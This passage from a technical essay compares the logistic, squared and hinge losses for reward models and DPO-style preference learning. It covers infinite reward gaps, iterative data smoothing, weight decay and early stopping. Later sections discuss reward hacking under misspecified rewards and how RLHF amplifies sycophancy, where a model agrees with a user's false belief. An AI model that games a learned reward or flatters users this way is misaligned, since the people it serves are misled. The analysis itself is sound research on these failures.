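At a gap of 1, the heavier penalty almost cancels the error, but it also prevents most of the improvement that a correct reward would have allowed. For any β, a large enough gap still outweighs the penalty.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make this argument against DPO. If one answer always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap between them, and the best policy never gives the losing answer, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty therefore constrains the policy less as preferences become more one-sided. A small sample can have the same effect, because an answer that 80% of people prefer, as in the earlier case, may win every comparison in the sample.

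They tested the argument on three actions and three comparisons, in which the first action beat both others and the second beat the third. They trained a policy with DPO for 18,000 steps on each of ten random seeds. At every β they tried, the policy ended up always choosing the first action. They consider the opposite case, in which an answer never wins, more common in real data. With many possible answers and few comparisons, some answers will never have won, and DPO pushes their probability towards zero on very little evidence.

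Tang and colleagues agree that the logistic loss drives the gap to infinity when the data are perfectly separable, that is, when some reward function ranks every training pair correctly. One of their two reasons for not worrying much is that real preferences are almost never deterministic. This is true of populations of raters, but not of pairs with only a few labels.

Their other, stronger reason is that the slope of the logistic loss shrinks as the gap widens, so some regularization remains in practice. If each training step widens a gap by 1 − σ(gap), the first step adds 0.5, but reaching a gap of 3 takes about 22 steps, a gap of 5 about 150 and a gap of 10 about 22,000. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved a general result of this kind for linear models in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. As gradient descent continues, the weights grow without limit, but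 their direction slowly approaches the one that separates the data with the widest margin. But the optimizer can weaken this regularization. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so shrinking slopes slow it down less.

The result about direction also helps explain why Zhu and colleagues stress long-tailed data. If all the learned rewards grow in proportion, a developer can undo the effect by raising β, because multiplying the rewards by 10 changes the best policy in the same way as dividing β by 10. In the example with A, B and C, only C's gap grows, while the gap between A and B stays at 1, so a β large enough to limit C's effect on the policy also suppresses the correct preference for A over B.

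Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think the problem is less serious for separately trained reward models than for DPO. In practice, developers regularize those models and stop training before the gaps become extreme. The resulting reward is underfitted, so the KL penalty still has an effect, a protection that DPO loses. Zhu and colleagues, however, study separate reward models and blame the infinite gap for their failures too. The diagnosis is also disputed for DPO. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists several hypotheses, including weak regularization from the shape of the implicit reward and too much similarity between winning and losing answers. It also proposes a further cause, the lack of normalization in the implicit reward.

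### Iterative data smoothing

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose keeps the logistic loss and changes the labels. An ordinary label is 1 for the winner. A soft label y between 0 and 1 treats the comparison as if the recorded winner had won only a fraction y of the time, and the loss becomes:

y · log(1 + exp(−gap)) + (1 − y) · log(1 + exp(gap))

The loss is smallest when the gap is log(y/(1 − y)), which is finite for any y below 1. A label of 0.73 gives a gap of about 1, and a label of 0.5 gives a gap of 0.

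Training starts with all rewards equal and all labels at 1, and then repeats two steps:

1. Take a gradient step on the reward model, with step size α, using the current labels.
2. Move each label part of the way towards the reward model's own prediction: new y = (1 − γ) · y + γ · σ(gap).

The two steps run at different speeds. The gap for a pair changes at a rate proportional to α times the pair's share of the comparisons, while its labels change at the rate γ regardless of how often the pair occurs. For a common pair, the gap reaches the value that fits the recorded wins before the labels have changed much. For a rare pair, the gap is still near 0 when the labels start to change, so the prediction is about 0.5 and the labels move towards it. With γ = 0.7, the value used in the language-model experiments, a label whose gap stays near 0 goes from 1 to 0.65, then to 0.55 and 0.51. The label's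 effect on the reward shrinks at the same rate, so all the later updates together add only 43% of the first.

For a pair that raters compared once, one can work out where the process ends. Zhu and colleagues describe it with two differential equations, in which the label falls in proportion to the rise in the gap. If s is the pair's share of the data, the two come to rest when

gap = (α · s/γ) · (1 − σ(gap))

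If α · s/γ is 0.01, the final gap is 0.005 and the label is 0.501. At a value of 1, the gap is 0.40 and the label is 0.60, and even at 100 the gap is 3.4. Smoothing therefore makes the infinite gap finite, and negligible for a rare enough pair.

The algorithm doesn't preserve correct reward gaps indefinitely, however. Zhu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and every pair compared, it stops changing the rewards only when they are all equal. Its benefit therefore depends on stopping after it has learned the common pairs but before their labels fade too. A second version, which leaves the labels alone and gives less weight to comparisons on which the model is unsure, can settle at the true reward. It nevertheless performed worse in preliminary experiments and overfitted, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that results about unlimited data may have little bearing on models with many parameters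 and few samples.

Zhu and colleagues first tested smoothing on simulated bandits with 10 and 20 responses and 60 comparisons, arranged as in the hard example. Under ordinary training, the reward model's loss on the full set of pairs eventually rose, and the policy learned to hack the reward. A pessimistic method, which lowers the rewards of rarely compared responses, also failed, possibly because nothing bounded the rewards. With smoothing, the loss continued to fall, and the policy reached the best true reward even with a weak KL penalty. These results come from one random seed, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends heavily on which comparisons occur.

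The second test used language models. The researchers replaced the labels in a public dataset of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness with choices sampled from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the true reward. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels and optimized a 125-million-parameter policy against each. With ordinary training, the reward models began to overfit after one or two epochs, and the policy's true reward fell within a few thousand steps of PPO. With smoothing, the held-out loss kept falling and the true reward kept rising. On a summarization dataset, the two kinds of reward model differed much less in held-out loss and accuracy, but the policies still differed clearly in true reward.

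This is good evidence that the certainty of individual labels matters, but weaker evidence against the logistic loss, which both reward models used. One can argue that a soft label gives the loss a minimum at a finite gap, which removes the feature that Zhu and colleagues criticize. But smoothing also reduces the influence of rare comparisons, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. Zhu and colleagues also name a different cause in their conclusion than in their introduction. They identify the variance of the human preference data as the underlying source and allow that bias may contribute. On that reading, the logistic loss enlarges an error that a small sample produces.

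### Bounded rewards, weight decay and early stopping

Limiting the rewards keeps the gap finite but does not remove all of the damage. In Rashidinejad and Tian's version, which keeps every score between 0 and 1, the unlucky label still lowers true reward by 0.154, compared with 1 without the bound. In the table above, when a limit holds the gap at 1, the policy at β = 1 still gets less true reward than the reference policy. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term to the training of the reward model, proves that the best gap is then finite, and presents this as a guarantee against overoptimization. However, a finite gap can still favour the wrong answer, and that is enough to mislead a policy under strong optimization.

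Weight decay does better in the three-response example. It adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the parameters, which here are simply the three rewards:

average logistic loss + (λ/2) · (r(A)² + r(B)² + r(C)²)

With λ = 0.01, the rewards after the unlucky label are 0.46 for A, −0.52 for B and 0.06 for C. A again has the highest reward, and the gap between A and B is still close to 1. The order is correct for any λ above about 0.0015, because the penalty is the same for every response, while the single comparison with C contributes only about a thousandth of the average loss. The equation for a rare pair under smoothing has the same form as the equation for a pair whose squared gap is penalized in this way, with γ/α in place of λ. An old and simple remedy can therefore remove the infinite gap without replacing the logistic loss.

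Real reward models have billions of parameters, and penalizing those restrains a particular score much less directly. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) points out that weight decay assumes parameters are centred on zero, which can harm fine-tuning by encouraging a pretrained model to forget what it has learned. The paper instead penalizes distance from the starting model.

Early stopping needs no penalty at all. Zhu and colleagues show why it can work in their Theorem 3.1. If all rewards start equal, then after one gradient step the difference between two responses' rewards is proportional to the difference between their wins minus losses. After the unlucky draw in the example, the totals are:

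| Response | Wins | Losses | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 731 | 270 | 461 |
| B | 269 | 731 | −462 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One step puts A first by a wide margin, although full training on the same labels with the same loss would put C infinitely far ahead. A response that appears in one comparison can score at most 1, so a single lucky win cannot outscore a long record of success. One step also ranks the good response first in the earlier example with ten bad responses, because it won seven comparisons and lost three, for a total of 4, while each lucky response has a total of 1.

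One step on the squared or hinge loss would produce the same ranking. At a gap of 0, each of the three losses has the same slope for every pair, and the three slopes differ only by a constant factor. DPO also starts from a gap of 0, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference policy. Any harm peculiar to the logistic loss must arise later in training.

Counting wins minus losses can also misrank responses, because a response can get a high total by appearing often against weak opponents. Suppose that a mediocre response beats a poor one in 731 of 1,000 comparisons, and that an excellent response beats the mediocre one in their only comparison. The mediocre response then has a total of 461 and the excellent one a total of 1. Early stopping would rank the mediocre response first, whereas full training would rank the excellent one first. If every prompt has just one labelled pair, the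 totals are always 1 and −1. In that case, without features shared across prompts, stopping early limits the size of the gap but cannot correct a wrong label.

Developers commonly stop early. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports training a 72-billion-parameter reward model with the logistic loss for one epoch, after longer schedules gave worse results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes one epoch as common practice but cites several recent projects that did well with two or more. Soudry and colleagues show that further training can improve a classifier even while its validation loss rises, which may make the right stopping point hard to see. The loss can rise this way because the logistic loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If all gaps double, the loss on a held-out pair with a gap of −3 goes from 3.05 to 6.00, although the model ranks every pair as before.

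In their language-model experiments, Zhu and colleagues optimized each policy against the reward model with the lowest validation loss, which directly tests early stopping. For ordinary training, that model came from before overfitting began. The policy's true reward still fell within a few thousand steps. The KL penalty was very light, with a weight of 0.001, so even moderate errors in the learned reward could have caused the decline. An infinite reward gap could not have caused it, because reward-model training had stopped long before any gap could approach infinity.

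## What squared and hinge losses learn instead

Early stopping keeps the reward gap finite by ending training while the logistic loss is still widening it. The squared and hinge losses don't need early stopping for this, because both reach their lowest value on a label at a gap of 1. But the three losses also estimate different quantities, and would do so even if every pair had unlimited labels.

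### What each loss estimates for one pair

Let η be the share of people who prefer the first of two answers. With unlimited labels, the average loss at a given gap is

η · f(gap) + (1 − η) · f(−gap)

where f is the loss function. For the logistic loss, the lowest point is at log(η/(1 − η)), the log-odds of a win, as Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. For the squared loss, the expression simplifies to gap² − 2(2η − 1) · gap + 1, which is lowest at 2η − 1. For the hinge loss, it is a straight line between gaps of −1 and 1, namely 1 − (2η − 1) · gap. The lowest point is therefore at one end of that range, at 1 if most people prefer the first answer and at −1 if most prefer the second.

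| Win rate η | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 | 1 or more |

If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, only the logistic loss recovers the true gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues doubt that the log-odds are worth recovering, because on that scale an improvement in win rate from 95% to 96.6% counts as much as one from 50% to 60%. They designed IPO to maximize the win rate itself, so that every percentage point counts equally.

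The differences carry over to the policy. Suppose β is 1 and the reference policy gives both answers the same probability. With the logistic loss, if 51% of people prefer an answer, the policy makes it 1.04 times as likely as its rival, and if 99% prefer it, 99 times as likely. With the squared loss, the factors are 1.02 and 2.7. With the hinge loss, the factor is 2.7 in both cases, because the learned reward difference depends on which answer the majority prefers but not on the size of the majority.

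Statisticians call a loss proper if minimizing it estimates a probability. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, require that the best gap be a function of η that depends only on the loss. They list the logistic, squared and squared hinge losses as examples. The ordinary hinge loss isn't on their list, and the table shows why it doesn't belong there. At a win rate of 50% it has no single best gap, and a gap of 1 could mean a win rate of 51% or 99%, so the gap doesn't determine the probability. The flat stretch above the margin doesn't cause this problem, because the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − gap)², has the same flat stretch and its best gap is still 2η − 1. Between −1 and 1, its average equals that of the squared loss, so the two have the same best gap.

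With a single label per pair, the squared loss cannot estimate the win rate η, so its target is a gap of 1 for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for this uniform target because it exaggerates small differences in quality and shrinks large ones. The criticism is fair for isolated labels, but if a pair has many labels, or if the model treats many pairs as similar, conflicting labels pull the gap back towards 2η − 1.

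### Why the squared loss depends on who was in the comparison

With three or more responses to a prompt, the reward gaps are no longer independent, because the gap between the first and third must equal the sum of the other two. If the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the log-odds are 1 for each neighbouring pair and 2 for the outer pair, so they add up. The squared loss's targets are 0.46 for each neighbouring pair, which sum to 0.92, but 0.76 for the outer pair. No three rewards can meet all of these targets, so the fitted rewards are a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs in the data.

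If both answers in each comparison come independently from the same distribution μ, the compromise has a simple form. Write P(y beats y′) for the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. At the minimum, changing the reward of a response y slightly must leave the average loss unchanged, which requires

average over y′ from μ of [ r(y) − r(y′) − (2 · P(y beats y′) − 1) ] = 0

Solving for r(y) gives twice the average win rate of y against responses from μ, plus a constant that is the same for every y. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues reach an equivalent result by starting from the goal of maximizing a policy's win rate against μ. They show that individual labels are enough to train this policy, without first measuring average win rates.

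The learned reward of a response therefore depends on which responses it is compared with. Suppose that a good, a mediocre and an awful response have true rewards of 1, 0 and −5. If the good and mediocre responses each supply 45% of the data, the squared loss puts the good one 0.42 above the mediocre one. If the awful response supplies 90% and the others 5% each, the gap shrinks to 0.05, because the good and mediocre responses both win almost all their comparisons. The logistic loss gives a gap of 1 in both cases. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for IPO in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, showing that under conditions that resemble this example, sampling more from the better responses always widens the learned gaps among them. The case where poor responses dominate the data matters more for a policy that has improved well beyond its data, because a reward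 based on beating poor responses hardly separates good ones.

Sampling can also change the order of the rewards when preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 60% of the time, and Y beats Z 95% of the time. If the three have equal shares of the data, Y has an average win rate of 62% and X only 57%, so the squared loss puts Y first even though most people prefer X to either rival. If Z's share falls below 22%, X comes first. Chen and colleagues show that no fixed sampling distribution avoids such reversals for every set of preferences. With K responses, the choice of distribution can in some cases put the best response in any position but the last. They also show that sampling preserves the order under a condition that Bradley-Terry satisfies. For any three responses in order of preference, the best must beat the worst at least as often as it beats the middle one,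 and at least as often as the middle one beats the worst. The example breaks the second part, because Y beats Z more often than X does.

This is not a reason to prefer the logistic loss, however. At its minimum, the average win rate that the reward model predicts for each response must equal the actual average:

average over y′ from μ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = average win rate of y

The left side rises with r(y) and is the same function for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate always gets a higher reward. The logistic loss therefore ranks the responses exactly as the squared loss does, and it also puts Y first when the shares are equal. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyses DPO through the same two quantities, the average win rate in the data and the one the current model predicts. This argument assumes unlimited comparisons between independently drawn responses.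 A real dataset often has just two responses per prompt, and then the loss can average only across prompts whose responses have similar features.

### Whether the ranking comes out right

A loss is consistent if minimizing it on unlimited data ranks every pair as the majority does. This is easy to achieve if the model can set each pair's gap independently. At a gap of 0, the average loss has slope (2η − 1) · f′(0), where f′(0) is the slope of the loss function at 0. For all three losses f′(0) is negative, so the average loss falls as the gap moves towards the majority's choice. Tang and colleagues cite the general theorem, which covers every smooth convex loss for which f′(0) is negative. The hinge loss has a kink at 1, but the argument about the slope at 0 still applies.

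For the logistic loss, Wills and colleagues also bound the accuracy of a DPO policy, meaning how often it makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other than the reference policy does. This accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess loss, which is the average loss minus its lowest possible value. An excess of 0.02 thus limits the shortfall to 20 percentage points, and an excess of 0.0002 limits it to 2. Because the guarantee concerns an average over the pairs in the data, it is no use for a pair that makes up a thousandth of them. Both answers in a correctly ranked pair may also have become less likely.

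A reward model gives each answer one score, so the gaps between different pairs of answers can't all be set independently. Tang and colleagues only conjecture that some of these results carry over in practice to such models when Bradley-Terry is roughly right. With the hinge loss, the ranking can be wrong even when Bradley-Terry is exactly right. Suppose that P beats Q 55% of the time and Q beats R 60% of the time, so that under Bradley-Terry P beats R 65% of the time, and that all three pairs are equally common. Four candidate sets of rewards then have these average hinge losses, summed over the three pairs.

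| Rewards of P, Q, R | Total hinge loss |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 2.76 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 2.56 |
| 1.1, 1, 0 | 2.53 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2.51 |

The last row gives the lowest loss that any rewards can achieve. The hinge loss gives P and Q the same reward, although people prefer P and the labels are unlimited and honest. Raising P above Q would slightly reduce the loss on their own pair but increase it by more on the pair of P and R. The gap between P and R is already 1, and widening it further increases the loss from labels that favour R without reducing the loss from labels that favour P. On the same data, the squared loss ranks the three correctly, with P 0.10 above Q and Q 0.20 above R. The hinge loss is therefore the least reliable of the three losses when preferences are weak, even with unlimited data.

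### The three responses after an unlucky label

With little data, the main difference between the losses is how far a misleading label shifts the learned rewards. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, A is the good response, B and C are bad, A beats B in 731 of 1,000 comparisons, and C wins its only comparison with A. B and C are never compared, so each loss can fit the other two pairs exactly. The hinge loss for C's win over A is zero whenever C's reward exceeds A's by at least 1, and the table uses a gap of exactly 1. The last three columns give the average true reward of the best KL-regularized policy when the reference policy is uniform. These figures are calculated from the formulas, not taken from a published experiment.

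| Loss | C above A | A above B | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1 | 0.46 | 0.327 | 0.230 | 0.00005 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0.332 | 0.245 | 0.00005 |
| Logistic | infinite | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reference policy has an average true reward of 0.333, and every entry in the table is lower. With all three losses, the learned reward ranks the bad response C first. At β = 1, the squared and hinge losses preserve about 70% of the reference policy's true reward, while the fully minimized logistic loss preserves none. At β = 0.1, this difference nearly disappears.

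The bounded gap limits the harm from a wrong label, but it also lowers the true reward when the label is right. A beats C 73% of the time, and in that case the logistic loss does best. Its policy at β = 1 never produces C and has a true reward of 0.73, compared with 0.58 for the hinge loss and 0.50 for the squared loss. The logistic loss also does best when averaged over both outcomes of the single comparison, with a true reward of 0.53, compared with 0.49 for the hinge loss and 0.43 for the squared loss. Relying entirely on one label works well here because the label is usually right and only one rival depends on it.

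The advantage reverses when there are many rivals. In the earlier example with ten bad responses, each compared once with the good one, the logistic loss gives the good response all the probability if it wins every comparison and none otherwise, for an average true reward of 0.04. The squared loss, and the hinge loss at its smallest solution, average 0.10 at β = 1, slightly above the reference policy's 0.09. Language models resemble this case more than the one with a single rival, so this result is a reason to prefer a bounded gap. Most of the improvement over the logistic loss comes from avoiding collapse, since the gain over the reference policy is very small.

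### A fourth response that nobody compared

None of the three losses constrains the reward of a response D that appears in no comparison, as with the unseen answers in the coverage argument. If a reward model happens to give D a reward 5 higher than A's, the policy at β = 1 gives D about 97% of the probability under either the squared or the hinge solution. If D's reward is 5 lower than A's, the policy almost never produces D.

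Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's loss has exactly one minimum when the comparison data contain every response that the reference policy can produce, but D does not contain them all. How strongly IPO regularizes also depends on which responses the data contain. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits the squared loss with holding the ratio between two answers' probabilities near its value under the reference policy, which the minimizer of DPO's loss on a finite dataset does not do. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that controlling the ratio does not control either probability, and that real data almost never supply enough constraints to make the best policy unique, so the regularization fails. Both descriptions are accurate, because the squared loss restrains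 the policy only on pairs that raters compared.

### How hard each loss pushes

The targets describe where training ends, while the slope of the loss determines how strongly a label changes the gap at each step. In the table, a positive number means the label widens the gap in the winner's favour, and a negative number means the label narrows it.

| Current gap | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
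| −3 | 0.95 | 8 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −8 | 0 |

Tang and colleagues attribute the different strengths of regularization to how each loss behaves at large positive gaps. The logistic loss keeps widening the gap, but more weakly as the gap grows. The hinge loss stops widening it at the margin, and the squared loss narrows it once it exceeds 1.

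The squared loss penalizes a reward gap for exceeding its target, which can shrink the gaps of other pairs that share features. Suppose a reward model has one feature and one weight, and the target gap is 1. The winner exceeds the loser on the feature by 4 in an easy pair and by 1 in a hard pair. The hinge loss reaches zero at a weight of 1, where the gaps are 4 and 1. The squared loss is lowest at a weight of 0.29, where the gaps are 1.18 and 0.29, because a larger weight would push the easy pair too far past the target. The model still ranks both pairs correctly, but the hard pair, which matters more, has less than a third of the gap it has under the hinge loss.

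Near the reference policy the losses are much more alike. Tang and colleagues show this with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function around a point by a polynomial. Around a gap of 0:

f(gap) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · gap + ½ · f″(0) · gap²

Here f″(0) measures how fast the slope changes. Since f′(0) is negative, the second term rewards wider gaps and so favours the winners. The third term penalizes gaps in either direction and so keeps the policy near the reference policy. For the logistic loss, f′(0) is −1/2 and f″(0) is 1/4, which gives

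log(1 + exp(−gap)) ≈ 0.693 − 0.5 · gap + 0.125 · gap²

The right side equals 0.125 · (gap − 2)² plus a constant, so for small gaps the logistic loss behaves like a squared loss whose target is a gap of 2. At a gap of 1, the approximation is 0.318 and the true value is 0.313. At a gap of 3, the approximation is again 0.318, but the true value is 0.049. The approximation therefore fails well before the gaps are large enough for the tails to matter.

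Every gap is 0 at the first gradient step, so among losses that are differentiable at 0, the choice of loss changes the length of that step, through f′(0), but not its direction. With plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, the squared loss's first step is four times as long as the logistic loss's and twice as long as the hinge loss's.

### Why equal β is not equal regularization

Tang and colleagues use the same expansion to convert between losses. A smooth loss with a given β behaves like IPO with β multiplied by f″(0)/|f′(0)|. For the logistic loss this factor is 1/2, so DPO at β = 0.1 starts out like IPO at β = 0.05. This agrees with the population targets, since the log-odds are about twice 2η − 1 when win rates are close to 50%. The hinge loss has no curvature at 0, so its factor is zero. Its gradient stays constant until the gap reaches 1, with no regularizing term before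 then.

A comparison of DPO and IPO at the same β is therefore partly a comparison of weak and strong regularization. Tang and colleagues advise a higher β for the logistic loss, and their experiments support this. In the three-response example at β = 1, the squared loss puts the well-measured gap between A and B at 0.46, when the true gap is 1. Lowering β to 0.46 corrects the balance between A and B but also enlarges the effect of C's lucky label, and the policy's true reward falls from 0.230 to 0.099. Part of the squared loss's advantage over the logistic loss at equal β came from stronger regularization of every gap. Changing β cannot remove the remaining difference, because the logistic loss's gap for C is infinite.

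A bounded gap also permits a large change in the policy. Under DPO-style methods, reaching a gap of 1 means shifting the odds between two answers by a factor of exp(1/β). *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) separates the multiplier in the loss from the β of the KL penalty and usually sets the multiplier to 0.05. At that value, the hinge loss stays above zero until the odds have shifted by a factor of about 485 million.

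The regularizing term in the expansion also differs from a KL penalty. Tang and colleagues show that the two would have the same gradient if the compared answers came from the current policy, but in offline training the answers come from a fixed dataset. The losses therefore penalize movement on answers that raters have already compared, whereas a KL penalty applies to whatever the policy now writes. Tang and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which the offline penalty has minima far from the reference policy, so reducing the penalty need not reduce the KL divergence. The two penalties move together near the reference policy, but a policy that has moved far away during training loses that protection under any of the three losses.

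### When the logistic and hinge losses agree on direction

Liu and colleagues describe DPO as a logistic regression and SLiC as almost a support vector machine, a classical method that fits the hinge loss while keeping the weights small. Soudry and colleagues showed that, for linear models on separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the widest-margin direction. A support vector machine finds the same direction but fixes the smallest gap at 1. In the limit, the logistic and hinge solutions rank all answers, seen or unseen, the same way, except possibly for ties, but differ in the scale of the rewards. A policy that picks the answer with the highest reward would behave the same under both.

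Preference datasets with one label per pair are often separable or nearly so, because a large model can fit nearly all the labels. The data on A, B and C are not separable, because the labels on A and B conflict. On these data, every loss gives the order C, A, B, but the gaps differ in their proportions as well as their scale. On separable data, the hinge loss by itself has many minima, and it matches the support vector machine only if something keeps the weights small.

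Minimizing the squared loss can give weights that point in a different direction from the widest-margin solution. Suppose a reward model scores answers on correctness and clarity. In one comparison, the winner is more correct by 1 and equally clear. In another, it is more correct by 2 and clearer by 1. The widest-margin solution gives correctness a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 0, for gaps of 1 and 2. The squared loss is lowest when both gaps are exactly 1, which requires a weight of 1 for correctness and −1 for clarity. The reward model then penalizes clarity, although no rater preferred a less clear answer. Adding a comparison in which the winner is clearer by 1 and equally correct changes the weights to 0.33 and 0.67.

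## Errors that full coverage and another loss would leave

In the example with correctness and clarity, one extra comparison stopped the reward model from penalizing clear answers. Other errors remain however many comparisons are added, because raters prefer the worse answer or the model can't represent what they prefer. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* describes reward hacking in these terms and stresses that human preferences may not accurately reflect the true objective. On this view, the labels and the model that learns from them are the first places to look for the cause.

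### Errors that shrink and errors that last

The error in a learned reward gap has two parts:

learned gap − true gap = (learned gap − limiting gap) + (limiting gap − true gap)

The limiting gap is the value that the learned gap would approach with unlimited labels of the same kind. The first part of the error comes from chance, as with the unlucky labels in the earlier examples, and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of labels. The second part does not depend on N.

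Suppose a short answer's true reward is 1 higher than a long one's, but raters choose the long one 60% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, they would choose it only 27% of the time if they judged by true reward. With the logistic loss, the gap between the learned rewards approaches 0.41 in favour of the long answer as the number of labels grows, so the lasting error is 1.41. The chance error is typically about 0.20 with 100 labels and 0.002 with a million.

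More labels therefore make the wrong order more likely. A majority favours the long answer 60% of the time with one label, 85% with 25 labels and 98% with 101. The table shows the result of training with each loss on a million labels. It also shows the true reward of the best KL-regularized policy, assuming that the short answer is worth 1, the long one is worth 0, and the reference policy gives them equal probability.

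| Loss | Learned gap for the long answer | True reward, β = 1 | True reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Logistic | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Squared | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Hinge | 1 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |

All three losses rank the worse answer first. The squared loss does the least damage because it produces the smallest gap, which is partly due to its stronger regularization at equal β.

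Liu and colleagues treat reward hacking as decision-making under misspecification. They write the true reward as u(y) = r̂(y) + ε(y), where r̂ is the learned reward, and they measure the damage at the answer ŷ with the highest learned reward:

u(ŷ) − (largest value of u(y) over all y)

This shortfall can be large even when the average error over the compared answers is small, because optimization selects answers that r̂ overrates. (Such answers have a negative ε in this notation, although the survey calls it positive.) The term ε covers every difference between r̂ and u, including chance errors and errors on answers absent from the data. The formula explains how any error does harm, but it doesn't identify biased labels as the source. The choice of remedy depends on the source, because averaging several reward models, as the survey suggests, cannot remove an error they all share.

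*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) isolates the kind of error that would remain with full coverage and a different loss. It models the learned reward as a weighted average of true acceptability and a spurious feature that raters reward. In its small example, RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looks predictive in training.

### Length, format and agreement

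Raters may prefer long, well-formatted answers out of bias or because such answers are often better. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations by using GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature. They tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each feature and three human judgments per pair. They compared the majority human choice with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, and three language models acting as judges.

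The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choice and at −0.12 with the human choice. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, the labels favoured the answer with list structure in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had it, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one had it.

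Rater bias explains only part of what this study found. For list structure, the reward models conflicted with people on only about 15% of the rewritten pairs, so the models had apparently learned a preference that raters have. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted on more than 50%. The labels slightly favoured jargon, and the models had learned from them a preference that people didn't share when the answers differed in little else. Labels can favour jargon without any rater bias if better answers happen to contain more technical terms. In that case, comparisons that vary only jargon would correct the models' preference, which makes the error a failure of coverage under Zhan and colleagues' definition.

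Length is also a mixed case. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that raters' chosen answers are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model favours long answers, while several newer ones, trained on data curated to counter this bias, penalize length and can prefer a short wrong answer to a correct one.

Agreement with the user is a clearer candidate for a lasting error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model of unlimited capacity, which removes chance and coverage from the problem. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief and divide the answers into those that agree and those that correct it. Under weak optimization, in the notation used here,

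change in the share of agreeing answers ≈ p(1 − p) · (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers) / β

where p is the share under the reference policy. If every agreeing answer scores 0.4 above every correcting one and β is 1, a share of 50% becomes 60%, while a share of 2% becomes only 3%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a reference policy confident of the facts leaves almost nothing to amplify. That holds only while optimization is weak. At β = 0.1, the exact solution raises the 2% share to 53%.

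If Bradley-Terry holds, the sign of the reward difference under the logistic loss depends on the average log-odds with which agreeing answers beat correcting ones. The win rate can give a different sign. Suppose one correcting answer faces ten equally common agreeing answers, nine of which beat it 60% of the time and one of which beats it 1% of the time. The agreeing answers win 54% of these comparisons on average, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so the logistic loss favours correction on average. The squared loss follows average win rates and favours agreement by 0.08. Changing the loss can therefore change the direction of the drift, and in this example the logistic loss has the better outcome.

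Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They also sampled N answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others.

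This test shows what optimization does with the tilt but not whether raters cause it, since real reward models also have finite data. The evidence about raters comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person may share the misconception.

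### Answers that persuade without being right

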